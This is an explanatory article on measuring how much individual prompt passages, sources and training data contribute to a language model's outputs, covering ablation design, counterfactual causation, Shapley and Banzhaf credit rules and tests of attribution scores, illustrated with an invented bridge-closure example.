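# Measuring how much individual arguments and sources contribute to an AI model's judgments

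## What it means for a source or argument to contribute to a judgment

A language model draws its conclusions from documents that a user pastes in, pages that a search tool fetches, arguments from people or other models, and the text it was trained on. In machine learning, attribution research is the study of how much each of these items mattered to a given output. The basic method is to compare the output with and without an item, and the difference is that item's contribution. Running the model again with something removed or replaced is called ablation.

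The judgment is the output to be explained, which may be a verdict, an answer, a numerical estimate, or the probability of one of these. A source is any separable piece of text the model receives, from a single sentence to a whole document. An argument is text that gives reasons for or against a conclusion, whether a person, another model, or the model itself wrote it.

An invented case shows why the comparison is hard. A city engineer asks a model whether to close a bridge and supplies three documents. Document A is an inspection report describing a crack in a girder. Document B is a newspaper article that repeats the inspector's finding. Document C is an engineering table that requires closure for cracks of that kind. The model recommends closing the bridge. Suppose for now that the model has no other information, so it would recommend closure only if it had both a report of the crack,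 from A or B, and the rule in C. How much did each document contribute?

### The counterfactual test

The natural way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to check whether the answer would have differed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces this idea to David Hume, who in 1748 described cause and effect as a relation in which "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Hume did not develop the idea further, and David Lewis built a full theory of causation on it in 1973.

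Table C passes the test because the model no longer recommends closure when the table is removed. Removing only inspection report A doesn't change the recommendation, because the newspaper article also mentions the crack. Removing only the article doesn't change it either, because the report remains. By this test, neither document contributed anything, even though the crack is the whole reason for closing the bridge and the recommendation disappears when both documents are removed.

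The same puzzle arises in elections. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* considers a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so no single vote passes the test, whereas in a 6–5 win each of the six winning votes does. Their solution, which Halpern had worked out earlier with Judea Pearl, is to apply the test under changed circumstances. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the remaining vote would have been critical, and that is enough to make it a cause of the actual 11–0 result. In the bridge example, the changed circumstance is a prompt without the article, where the inspection report decides the matter. Likewise, the article decides it when the report is missing. Both therefore count as causes, which seems right, but this doesn't settle how much credit each should get.

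Deleting documents from a prompt cannot always show which ones the model used, however credit is divided among them. Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows why. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes the children, so both count as causes. Billy is ruled out only if we also record whose rock hit. Deletion tests have the same gap, because they record only which documents were in the prompt and what the model concluded. The model may have learned of the crack from the inspection report alone, but the test results would be the same if it had also used the article.

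Duplicates like this are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long illustrated documents, where the text often restates what a chart shows and the summary repeats key figures. In one example, a polling figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, then again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. About a fifth of the questions in their main sample relied on a fact that also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark listed as evidence. Among questions about financial reports, the share was more than half.

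They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared more than once in the input, masked the evidence, and asked again. Four models kept between 76% and 94% of their correct answers when only the listed location was masked, but between 20% and 53% when every known copy was masked. So for roughly half of the correct answers (41–56%, depending on the model), masking only the listed location made the evidence look irrelevant even though the answer depended on it. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and for two of the models the masking failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. In most of those failures the fact was still visible somewhere on the page, which would make the measured effect too small.

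Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that deleting text might seem to answer. The first is whether the model's answer needs a particular passage, which deleting that passage alone settles. The second is whether the answer depends on the fact it states, which requires deleting every copy of that fact. The third is which copy the model actually used, which neither experiment can reveal.

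In the bridge case, the newspaper would have had nothing to repeat if the inspector had never visited, so document B depends on document A. Deleting A from the prompt still leaves B in place, because an ablation changes the text the model receives, not the events that produced it. Someone who wants to credit the inspector for the article's influence needs to know where the article came from, and has to get that information from outside the model.

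### Running the test on a language model

Nobody can make the members of a human committee forget the newspaper article and vote again, so we can only guess how they would have voted without it. The same experiment is easy to run on a language model because of what the model computes, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A procedure called a decoder picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats.

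Answering does not change the model, and an earlier run affects a later one only if someone puts its output back into the text. An engineer can therefore delete an article from the input, submit the rest, and see how the model responds without it. Generating a new response isn't necessary. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original answer, places it after the edited documents, and multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's successive tokens. The product is the probability that the model would give the same answer without the deleted text.

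Repeated runs can differ even when nobody edits anything, mainly because decoders often draw tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example of a customer-support agent, looking up the order has a probability of 64% and escalating the case 20%, so identical requests will sometimes lead to different actions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, which ought to make every run the same.

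Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that people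 who use language models as judges commonly assume, wrongly, that the models' judgments are repeatable.

If the recommendation about the bridge changes after a document is deleted, it might have changed anyway. Lewis faced the same problem with causes that only make their effects more likely. Under his later definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without that cause. For a model, this means measuring how much the probability of "close the bridge" falls when a document is removed. Some noise still remains and is worth measuring. When Yuan and colleagues gave one of their models identical inputs twice, the correctness of its answers changed on 3% of the control questions, which was small compared with the effects they were studying.

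### Causing a claim and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, because they contain it word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement.

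A source can contribute to a claim without supporting it if the model misreads the source. Suppose a line in the inspection report states that the crack has not grown since the previous visit, but the model misreads it and writes that the crack is growing. Nothing in the three documents supports this claim, yet the claim disappears if the engineer deletes that line, so the line caused the claim even though it contradicts it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case like this to explain why they measure contribution: someone who wants to correct the error needs to find the passage that the model misread, and a list of supporting passages won't include it.

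A source can also support a statement that the model would have made without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that would name Berlin as the capital of Germany without any document, but cites one that contains the answer.

Corroboration is a relation between two pieces of text. Anyone who can read both can check it, and as Worledge and colleagues note, it would hold just as well if a different model had written the same sentence. Contribution, by contrast, depends on the particular model. Two models might recommend closing the bridge in identical words, one because of table C and the other because it treats any crack as grounds for closure. Documents A and B can both corroborate the claim that the girder has a crack, so the duplicate article becomes a puzzle only when we ask what made the difference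 to the model's judgment. Whether a newspaper that merely repeats an inspector should raise anyone's confidence is a separate question.

### Text in the prompt and text from training

Worledge and colleagues used the term "contributive attribution" only for training data, comparing the actual model with one trained on everything except the source in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to sources in the prompt. In both cases the question is how the output would change without the source, but answering it takes far more computation for training data, because the model has to be retrained rather than just rerun.

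Researchers can test a document's effect in a prompt by deleting it and running the model again, which takes seconds, but many such tests add up. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that testing every token of a prompt directly takes as many runs as there are tokens, and they look for ways to use fewer. A training document can't simply be deleted from a finished model, because each document slightly changes the model's numerical parameters during training, and its effects mix with those of all the others. An exact comparison requires retraining the model without each document in turn, which is infeasible for a large model. Researchers therefore retrain on a small scale or estimate what retraining would have done.

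Measuring contribution also requires deciding what counts as a different answer. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without some source would have answered "3,475,000 meters", then on one of their definitions the source did not contribute, because only the wording would have changed. If it would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute, because that is a different claim.

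The two kinds of text can also substitute for each other. In practice, the model may know more than what is in the three documents. An engineering table is the sort of public document that a model may have seen in training, and if it did, deleting C from the prompt could change nothing. The rule may still have affected the judgment, through either the table or memory, and the test would not show the engineer which. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measures this difficulty for systems that answer from retrieved passages. Scores from deleting single passages were poor at sorting claims by where they came from, reaching 0.54 to 0.67 across six models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source was behind the claim. A low score for a document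 in the prompt means that the model could do without it, given everything else it had, but the model may still have used it.

### Who wants such measurements

People who oversee a model want to measure contributions so they can find the cause of a bad output. If the recommendation about the bridge is wrong, the cause might be a misread line, an outdated article, or a passage that somebody planted to steer the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their contribution scores to detect such planted passages. When the cause is in the training data, the same information can help determine how to repair the model and, as Worledge and colleagues stress, who is responsible for any harm.

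People who audit persuasion ask a somewhat different question, which is whether an argument changed the model's judgment through new facts or through fluency. Suppose a haulage company adds a well-written letter arguing that the bridge should stay open, and the model changes its recommendation. The letter plainly contributed, but an auditor would want to know whether a clumsier letter with the same facts would have done as well. Any organisation that lets a model decide between competing parties has reason to check this.

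In September 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google was testing a scheme that pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to its AI-generated responses. Participants see their monthly earnings but no detailed account of how Google calculates them. Google confirmed an early-stage pilot, and critics told the reporters that it looked more like legal cover than meaningful payment. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes how to measure value as an open question across this whole market.

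Publishers could go unpaid in cases like documents A and B. If two newspapers carry the same finding and a model answers from both, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so a company that paid strictly by the counterfactual test would owe neither anything. Paying both requires a rule for sharing credit among sources that can replace one another. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

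## Designing the comparison: what to remove, what to measure and how to test the scores

Before dividing credit between documents A and B, an evaluator has to decide what to remove from the prompt, what to put in its place, which feature of the output to record, and how many times to repeat the run. These choices can change a document's score even when the model stays the same.

### The unit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly treat each sentence as a source, but they also allow a source to be a document, a paragraph or a single word. Smaller units locate a cause more precisely, but they need more runs and split up text that works only as a whole. Suppose one line of table C puts the crack in category 3 and another line requires closure for category 3. Deleting either line reverses the recommendation, so each line gets the same score as the whole table, and the two scores add up to twice the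 table's. Merging units can also raise a score. The duplicates A and B each score zero separately, but a unit containing both gets the full score. The most useful unit is therefore sometimes the set of all passages that state a claim, though somebody has to find them first.

Splitting an item can also change how much credit it receives. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, work through a case that matches the bridge example without the newspaper article. Report A and table C are worth 0 alone and 1 together. The Shapley value, an item's average added value over all orders in which the items could arrive, gives each of them 1/2. If the table is split into its two lines and both are essential, whichever of the three pieces arrives last completes the case. Each piece therefore gets 1/3, and the table's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Burnat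 and Davidson worry about data sellers who register under several names to collect more money, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls a shell company attack. An analyst who splits one document more finely than another causes the same distortion by accident.

Some evidence suggests that single sentences are often too small a unit. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about long documents and cite chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, and a judge model scored whether the cited chunks were relevant and sufficient. In all 16 combinations of model and citation length, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 it was four to eight sentences. The models wrote these citations themselves, so the experiment measures whether the cited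 text supports a statement (corroboration), not whether it influenced the model (contribution). Still, a sentence that supports a claim only together with its neighbours probably shouldn't be deleted alone. Chunk size also affected which model scored higher. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter one by 0.536 to 0.398 with two-sentence chunks, but lost to it with four-sentence chunks.

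Continuous material such as audio and video has no natural units. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace answers to individual seconds of a recording. When they merged one-second units into four-second units and again selected the top fifth of each recording, only about half of the time included in either selection was included in both (0.50 for video and 0.42 for audio). They recommend fixing the unit length and reporting it.

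### The replacement

Deleting the inspection report shows what the model would have concluded if nobody had supplied it. Deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts all the text after the report. A blank placeholder of the same length keeps that text in place. Replacing the report with neutral text, such as an inspection report about the bridge's paint, tests whether the content mattered or whether any official-looking document would have had the same effect. Replacing it with opposing text, such as a report that finds no crack, tests how far the judgment would move if the evidence pointed the other way. Opposing text removes one reason and adds another, so it doesn't measure the same thing as deletion. For example, if a model recommends closure by default, out of caution, its judgment might not change when the report is deleted but might change a lot when a reassuring report replaces it.

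Altering an input can change a model's output just because the altered input is unusual. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. The paper calls this systematic skew missingness bias. Its severity depends on how much of the input is missing, so the effects of removing one document and removing ten may not be comparable.

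Researchers disagree about the safest replacement for text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a special mask token, on the grounds that it cancels a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input, but Sridhar and colleagues list special tokens among the substitutions that can cause the bias. Liaw and colleagues leave the text in place and weaken the model's attention to it, noting that there is no consensus on how to do this.

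Yan and colleagues measured the damage by hiding randomly chosen passages and recording how much less probable the model's original answer became. Using blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which makes a typical token about 3% less probable. Replacing every token with the average of the model's internal token representations lowered it by 1.70 nats per token, which divides a typical token's probability by more than five. This happened whichever passage they hid, so a large score under the second method would reveal almost nothing about the passage.

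For the same reason, they compare every result with the effect of hiding an equal number of random units. In one audio test, hiding the top-ranked fifth of the clip lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.144 nats per token. Hiding a random fifth lowered it by 0.075, so about half of the drop would have occurred whichever seconds they hid.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem limits what an ablation can prove. The models it tests look at an image, read about an action, rate its moral acceptability from 1 to 5 and explain the rating. A second model then decides whether the explanation rests on the text, the image or both. The researchers replace the evidence the explanation rests on with a grey patch or a generic placeholder sentence, ask again, and count how often the rating moves by at least one point. Across seven models, it moved in 49–66% of cases when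 the explanation rested on the text, but in only 31–44% when it rested on the image. Even when a model's explanation relied on the image, then, replacing the image often changed the rating by less than a point.

When the explanation rested on both, the rate was 64–79%, but those cases had two chances to count because a shift after either ablation was enough. Park and colleagues also caution that the patch and the placeholder can make the input less like what the model normally receives. They therefore describe the results as standardised tests of sensitivity to the input rather than definitive causal evidence about the model's internal mechanism. A rating may change because a grey rectangle is unusual, or stay the same because the model guesses what the image showed.

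### The outcome

The city engineer will act on a discrete verdict, but comparing only verdicts can miss large changes. If removing a document lowers the chance of "close the bridge" from 95% to 55%, the most common verdict stays the same. Recording how often each verdict occurs over many runs reveals the change. If the engineer asks how many years of service the bridge has left, the natural measure is the change in the average estimate, or in the median if a few extreme answers would distort the average.

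Where the software exposes token probabilities, an analyst can measure the probability of the original answer. This detects effects far too small to change a verdict, but it also detects changes in wording. Because of this sensitivity to wording, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, prefer to record whether the model still answers correctly.

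Many methods fit a linear model to the results, which predicts the outcome by adding up one number for each source present. Probabilities suit this badly. If each of two documents alone raises a verdict's probability from 50% to 80%, adding the two effects predicts 110%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore convert the probability p to its logit:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about 4.6 at 99%, and it has no upper or lower limit. Adding the two documents' effects now gives 2.77, which converts back to 94%. For a long answer, whose exact wording always has a tiny probability, the logit is almost equal to log p.

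Converting probabilities to logits can give a document a high score for a change that nobody would notice in practice. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. The logit is also infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem when twenty sampled runs all give the same verdict.

### The number of runs

If an analyst can read a verdict's probability directly from the model, one run per condition is enough, apart from the small numerical noise described earlier. Estimating the probability by counting verdicts takes far more runs, but it is often unavoidable, either because the software doesn't show the probabilities or because the model reasons at length first and its verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

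Suppose the model recommends closure in half of all runs, and the engineer wants to know whether removing a document changes that rate. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

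The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a change from 50% to 60%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the divisor is 0.01, so n = 7.84 × 49, or about 385 runs with the document and 385 without it. For a change half as large, from 50% to 55%, n is about 1,560, roughly four times as many.

A prompt with twenty documents needs one full condition and twenty ablated ones, so detecting ten-point changes takes 8,085 runs. Even with that many runs, if none of the documents mattered, one would on average appear to, because each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm. A stricter threshold fixes this but requires still more runs.

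Removing a document can bias the comparison by changing the positions of the others, and adding more runs doesn't fix this. Deleting document A makes B the first document, and some AI judges reverse their verdicts when two arguments simply swap places. The measured effect of A would then include the effect of moving B to first place. Replacing A with a placeholder of the same length keeps every other document where it was, but the result holds only for that order. Another method is to shuffle the documents and use the same set of orders with and without A, so that the effects of position average out. Shuffling gives a more general answer but adds variation between runs.

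### Testing the scores

A method's scores are predictions about what would happen if someone removed certain sources, so the obvious test is to remove them. The top-k log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, removes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except the top k)

If removing sources lowers the probability of the answer from 0.20 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by log 4, or about 1.39. When two methods choose different sources, the more important ones are those whose removal causes the larger drop.

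In the bridge case, leave-one-out scores, which record the effect of removing each source alone, give the reports of the crack no credit. The scores still pass the test perfectly with k = 1, because the test removes C and the model then drops its recommendation. The test also ignores sources that counted against the answer, such as the haulage company's letter, because it never removes low-scoring sources.

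The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks all the scores together. The tester removes sources at random several times, predicts each outcome by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the observed probabilities. Suppose a method gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 4, and the tester tries four subsets:

| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Observed probability of "close" | Observed rank |
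|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |
| A, C | 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 4 |

Two ranks are each off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

Because the LDS uses only ranks, it can miss how the sources combine. Scores of 3, 2 and 4 would put all four subsets in the right order and earn a perfect LDS of 1. But the summed scores would rise in even steps from 4 to 7, while the observed probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.80 once the prompt contains both the crack and the rule. The LDS detects duplicates better than single deletions do. If each source has an even chance of staying, both copies of a duplicated source are missing in a quarter of the trials, but with twelve copies, all of them would be missing in only one trial in 4,096.

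Both tests favour methods that resemble them. Trinh and colleagues compared AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, with ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations. On questions that require several documents, with the model Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT had a top-1 drop of 92 against ContextCite's 45. ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS, 0.87 against 0.85, so the choice of test determined which method looked better.

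Trinh and colleagues add the reverse experiment, which keeps only the top k sources and removes the rest. In one case, the top three passages alone restored all the accuracy that the full context had provided, but removing those three reduced it by only 44%. It took both experiments to show that the three passages were sufficient but not necessary, because others carried the same information.

Another approach is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with hostile instructions, which ContextCite nearly always ranked first. The tester has to confirm that the planted text changed the answer, since otherwise there is nothing to find. Planted instructions tend to be short, forceful and unlike the surrounding text, so finding them doesn't show that a method would detect a slight bias spread over ten ordinary articles.

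Trinh and colleagues added knowledge to the models themselves by training three of them further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked 1,987 questions, each accompanied by three passages from that collection and three from a collection left out of the extra training. Four attribution methods ranked the passages differently before and after the training, and the rankings' agreement was 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the scores to sort passages by collection, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

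The changed rankings may be correct, since a passage is less necessary if the model has memorised it. The labels in the sorting test also show only where the knowledge was available, not which copy the model used. The corresponding test for training data is to retrain the model without the suspected examples.

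## Choosing a rule for sharing credit

Ablation gives one outcome for each combination of sources, but an auditor usually wants one score for each source. Several rules convert the outcomes into scores, and their results differ even when every measurement is exact.

All of them start from a value function, written v(S), which gives the outcome for every subset S of the sources. Suppose the engineer has measured the probability of "close the bridge" for all eight subsets of documents A, B and C. This time the model is a little cautious by default and half remembers the closure rule, so the results are less clear-cut than in the all-or-nothing version of the case:

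| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "close" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A, B or both | 0.3 |
| C alone | 0.2 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.9 |

Together the documents raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so there is a gain of 0.8 to explain.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

The leave-one-out score of a source i compares the full set of sources, N, with the same set minus i:

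leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

C scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while A and B score 0, which leaves a quarter of the 0.8 gain unexplained. In other cases the scores add up to more than the gain. If the newspaper article didn't exist, A would score 0.7 and C 0.6, a total of 1.3 for the same gain.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953, for dividing what a group of players wins together. Imagine that the engineer adds the documents one at a time and credits each with the change it makes on arrival. The Shapley value is a document's average credit over all possible orders:

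| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.433 |

Every row adds up to 0.8, so the averages do too. For n sources, the general formula is

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

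The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Twenty sources have more than a million subsets, so in practice analysts estimate the value from a sample of subsets.

The Banzhaf value, which dates from 1964, uses the same differences but weights every subset equally:

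Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Document A adds 0.2 to an empty prompt, 0.7 to a prompt containing only C, and nothing to either prompt containing B. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 0.9 / 4 = 0.225, and B's is the same. C adds 0.1 to the empty prompt and 0.6 to each of the other three, so its value is 0.475. The three values total 0.925, which is more than the 0.8 that all three documents together add to the empty prompt.

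### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, known as axioms. Here φ(i) is the score of source i, and S is any subset without the sources in question:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the whole gain. | Σ φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Sources with the same effect in every situation get the same score. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all S, then φ(i) = φ(j) |
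| Null player | A source that never changes the outcome gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for all S, then φ(i) = 0 |
| Additivity | The score for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of the two scores. | φ(i; v + w) = φ(i; v) + φ(i; w) |

Shapley assumed that an empty group has a value of zero. A language model still answers when the prompt contains no documents, so *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures gains relative to that answer. This is why v(∅) appears in the first row.

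Additivity matters if the engineer also tracks a second verdict, such as "restrict the bridge to light traffic". The model can't give both verdicts at once, so the probability that it gives one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Additivity requires a document's credit for this combined probability to equal the sum of its credits for the two verdicts. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider this axiom harder to defend than efficiency and the null-player rule, because the two outcomes may depend on each other.

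Leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Rules that satisfy the other three axioms, whether or not they satisfy efficiency, are called semivalues. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) reports that efficiency is the most disputed axiom in machine learning, because many users need only a ranking. In the bridge case, Shapley and Banzhaf values give the same ranking, with C first and A and B tied.

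The same product can often be made in several ways. A programmer, for example, can use an existing library or write the code from scratch. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that the efficiency and additivity axioms together make credit depend only on the route actually taken, provided that no contribution can lower the value and no score is negative. A publisher whose article would have led a model to the same answer therefore gets no credit if the search tool fetched a competitor's article instead.

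Adding the null-player axiom can create a bad incentive. In the proof, a creator chooses between a nearly worthless construction of her own and a valuable one that rests entirely on someone else's work. Under the axiom, she gets full credit for the first and none for the second, which gives her a reason to choose the nearly worthless one.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's election suggests a score of another kind, which measures how far each vote was from being decisive. The degree of responsibility is

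1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the item. Chockler and Halpern therefore give each voter a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 win, where k is 5, and each winning voter a degree of 1 in the 6–5 win, where k is 0. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

In the bridge example, we can treat the verdict as yes-or-no, with the model answering "close" when it gives that answer a probability above one half. Deleting C alone reverses the verdict, so C has a degree of 1. Deleting A reverses it only if B has already been deleted, so A has a degree of 1/2, and the same holds for B. These degrees add up to 2 and aren't shares of a whole.

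An item can have a low degree because it had a backup, even if it alone produced the result. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the bottle, Suzy's degree is only 1/2, although her rock broke it.

The election also shows how far this score can differ from the Banzhaf value. Suppose that removing a supporter's vote means giving it to the other candidate. In the 11–0 win, a vote is decisive when exactly five of the other ten supporters remain. This happens in 252 of the 1,024 subsets, so each vote's Banzhaf value is 0.246. In the 6–5 win, all five other supporters must remain, which happens in only one of 32 subsets, so the value is 0.031. The closer result raises each winning voter's responsibility from 1/6 to 1 but cuts the Banzhaf value by about seven-eighths, because the candidate loses most of the imagined elections with or without that vote. For the same reason, six passages that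 are all essential to a verdict would each have a Banzhaf value of only 0.031.

The Shapley value also works for yes-or-no verdicts, and it can make distinctions that the degree of responsibility misses. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) considers a decision that requires feature 1 together with either feature 2 or both of features 3 and 4. Feature 1 gets 7/12, feature 2 gets 3/12, features 3 and 4 get 1/12 each, and a fifth feature with no effect gets 0. The degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for each of features 2, 3 and 4, even though features 3 and 4 are both needed to do what feature 2 does alone.

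### Which rule to use

The four rules answer different questions about the bridge:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | What changes if we withdraw only this document? |
| Shapley | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.433 | 0.8 | How should we divide the whole gain? |
| Banzhaf | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.475 | 0.925 | What does the document add on average, if any of the others may be missing? |
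| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | How close was the document to being decisive? |

An auditor who finds an error in the inspection report needs the leave-one-out score, which shows whether the recommendation would change without that report. This rule also takes the least computation. If the auditor suspects that somebody planted a false claim in two places, the degree of responsibility is more useful. Deleting one copy at a time would leave the recommendation unchanged, so both copies would get a leave-one-out score of zero, but the degree of responsibility would give each a positive score.

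Paying publishers from a fixed budget requires shares that add up to the total, which favours the Shapley value. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies it to search engines that write answers. The method splits an answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best support for each point. Suppose the inspection report supports the point about the crack with a rating of 1 and the newspaper article supports it with 0.6. If the report comes first, it adds 1 and the article adds nothing. If the article comes first, it adds 0.6 and the report adds 0.4. Averaging over both orders gives the report 0.7 and the article 0.3. But the ratings measure how well a source supports the answer, so a publisher could be paid for an answer that its article did not influence.

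The Banzhaf value suits rankings based on noisy measurements. Wang and Jia, studying training data, proved that it tolerates the largest measurement errors of any semivalue before two clearly different items can swap places. Its advantage over Shapley is slight with three documents. If the eight probabilities in the bridge case had independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in A's score would be 0.71 times that size for Banzhaf, 0.75 for Shapley and 1.41 for leave-one-out.

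### Whether exact scores can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that scores from a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear, can be uninformative about how a model responds to small changes in its input. Completeness, a form of efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP, the most popular way of applying Shapley values to model inputs, has both properties.

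A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's income, gives a 60% chance of approval, and would give the same 60% if the income were slightly higher or lower. Completeness fixes the score for income at 0.6 minus the model's average output over the baseline. If that average is 0.2, the score is 0.4, and if it is 0.8, the score is −0.2, even though a small raise would not change the applicant's chance of approval in either case.

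Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for models as flexible as neural networks, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the actual input. In the worst case, someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Consistent with this, SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, came close to random guessing in their experiments on eight datasets, though some simpler methods did better on tabular data.

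The theorem assumes inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't directly apply to deleting documents. A document is either in the prompt or not, and its score comes from comparing those two cases. The warning does apply if the engineer uses A's score to guess the effect of changing the crack's length in the report from 5 millimetres to 3, because none of the eight prompts tested that change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly, which here means editing the report and running the model again.

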